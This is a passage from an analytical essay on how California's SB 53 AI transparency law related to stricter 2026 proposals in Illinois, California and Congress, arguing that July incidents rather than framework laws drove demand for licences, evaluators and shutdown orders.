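Most of the stricter texts of 2026 build on the framework. Illinois requires an auditor to check it, the July bill would have set its minimum content, and Newsom asks in his order how it could be independently verified. Congress could borrow SB 53's wording because California had already negotiated it with the industry. Supporters can also say that eleven months of experience settled whether transparency was enough, which argument had not done. In 2024 a governor could hope that it would be, but by late 2026 even the law's sponsors said that it wasn't.

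But the incidents did more than the disclosures to change politicians' minds, and SB 53 did not reveal those incidents. Some of the new proposals, such as an emergency shutdown order or a cap on automated research, could exist without a safety framework.

Congress had never passed a framework law, yet by December its members were proposing licences, government evaluators and limits on pace, much as California was. California already had a framework law, so the similarity suggests that such a law neither strongly blocks alternatives nor is essential to them. The comparison is imperfect because Congress could copy from the states' laws. It still suggests that the July incidents created most of the demand for stricter rules, while the framework laws supplied definitions and a document for the new rules to build on.
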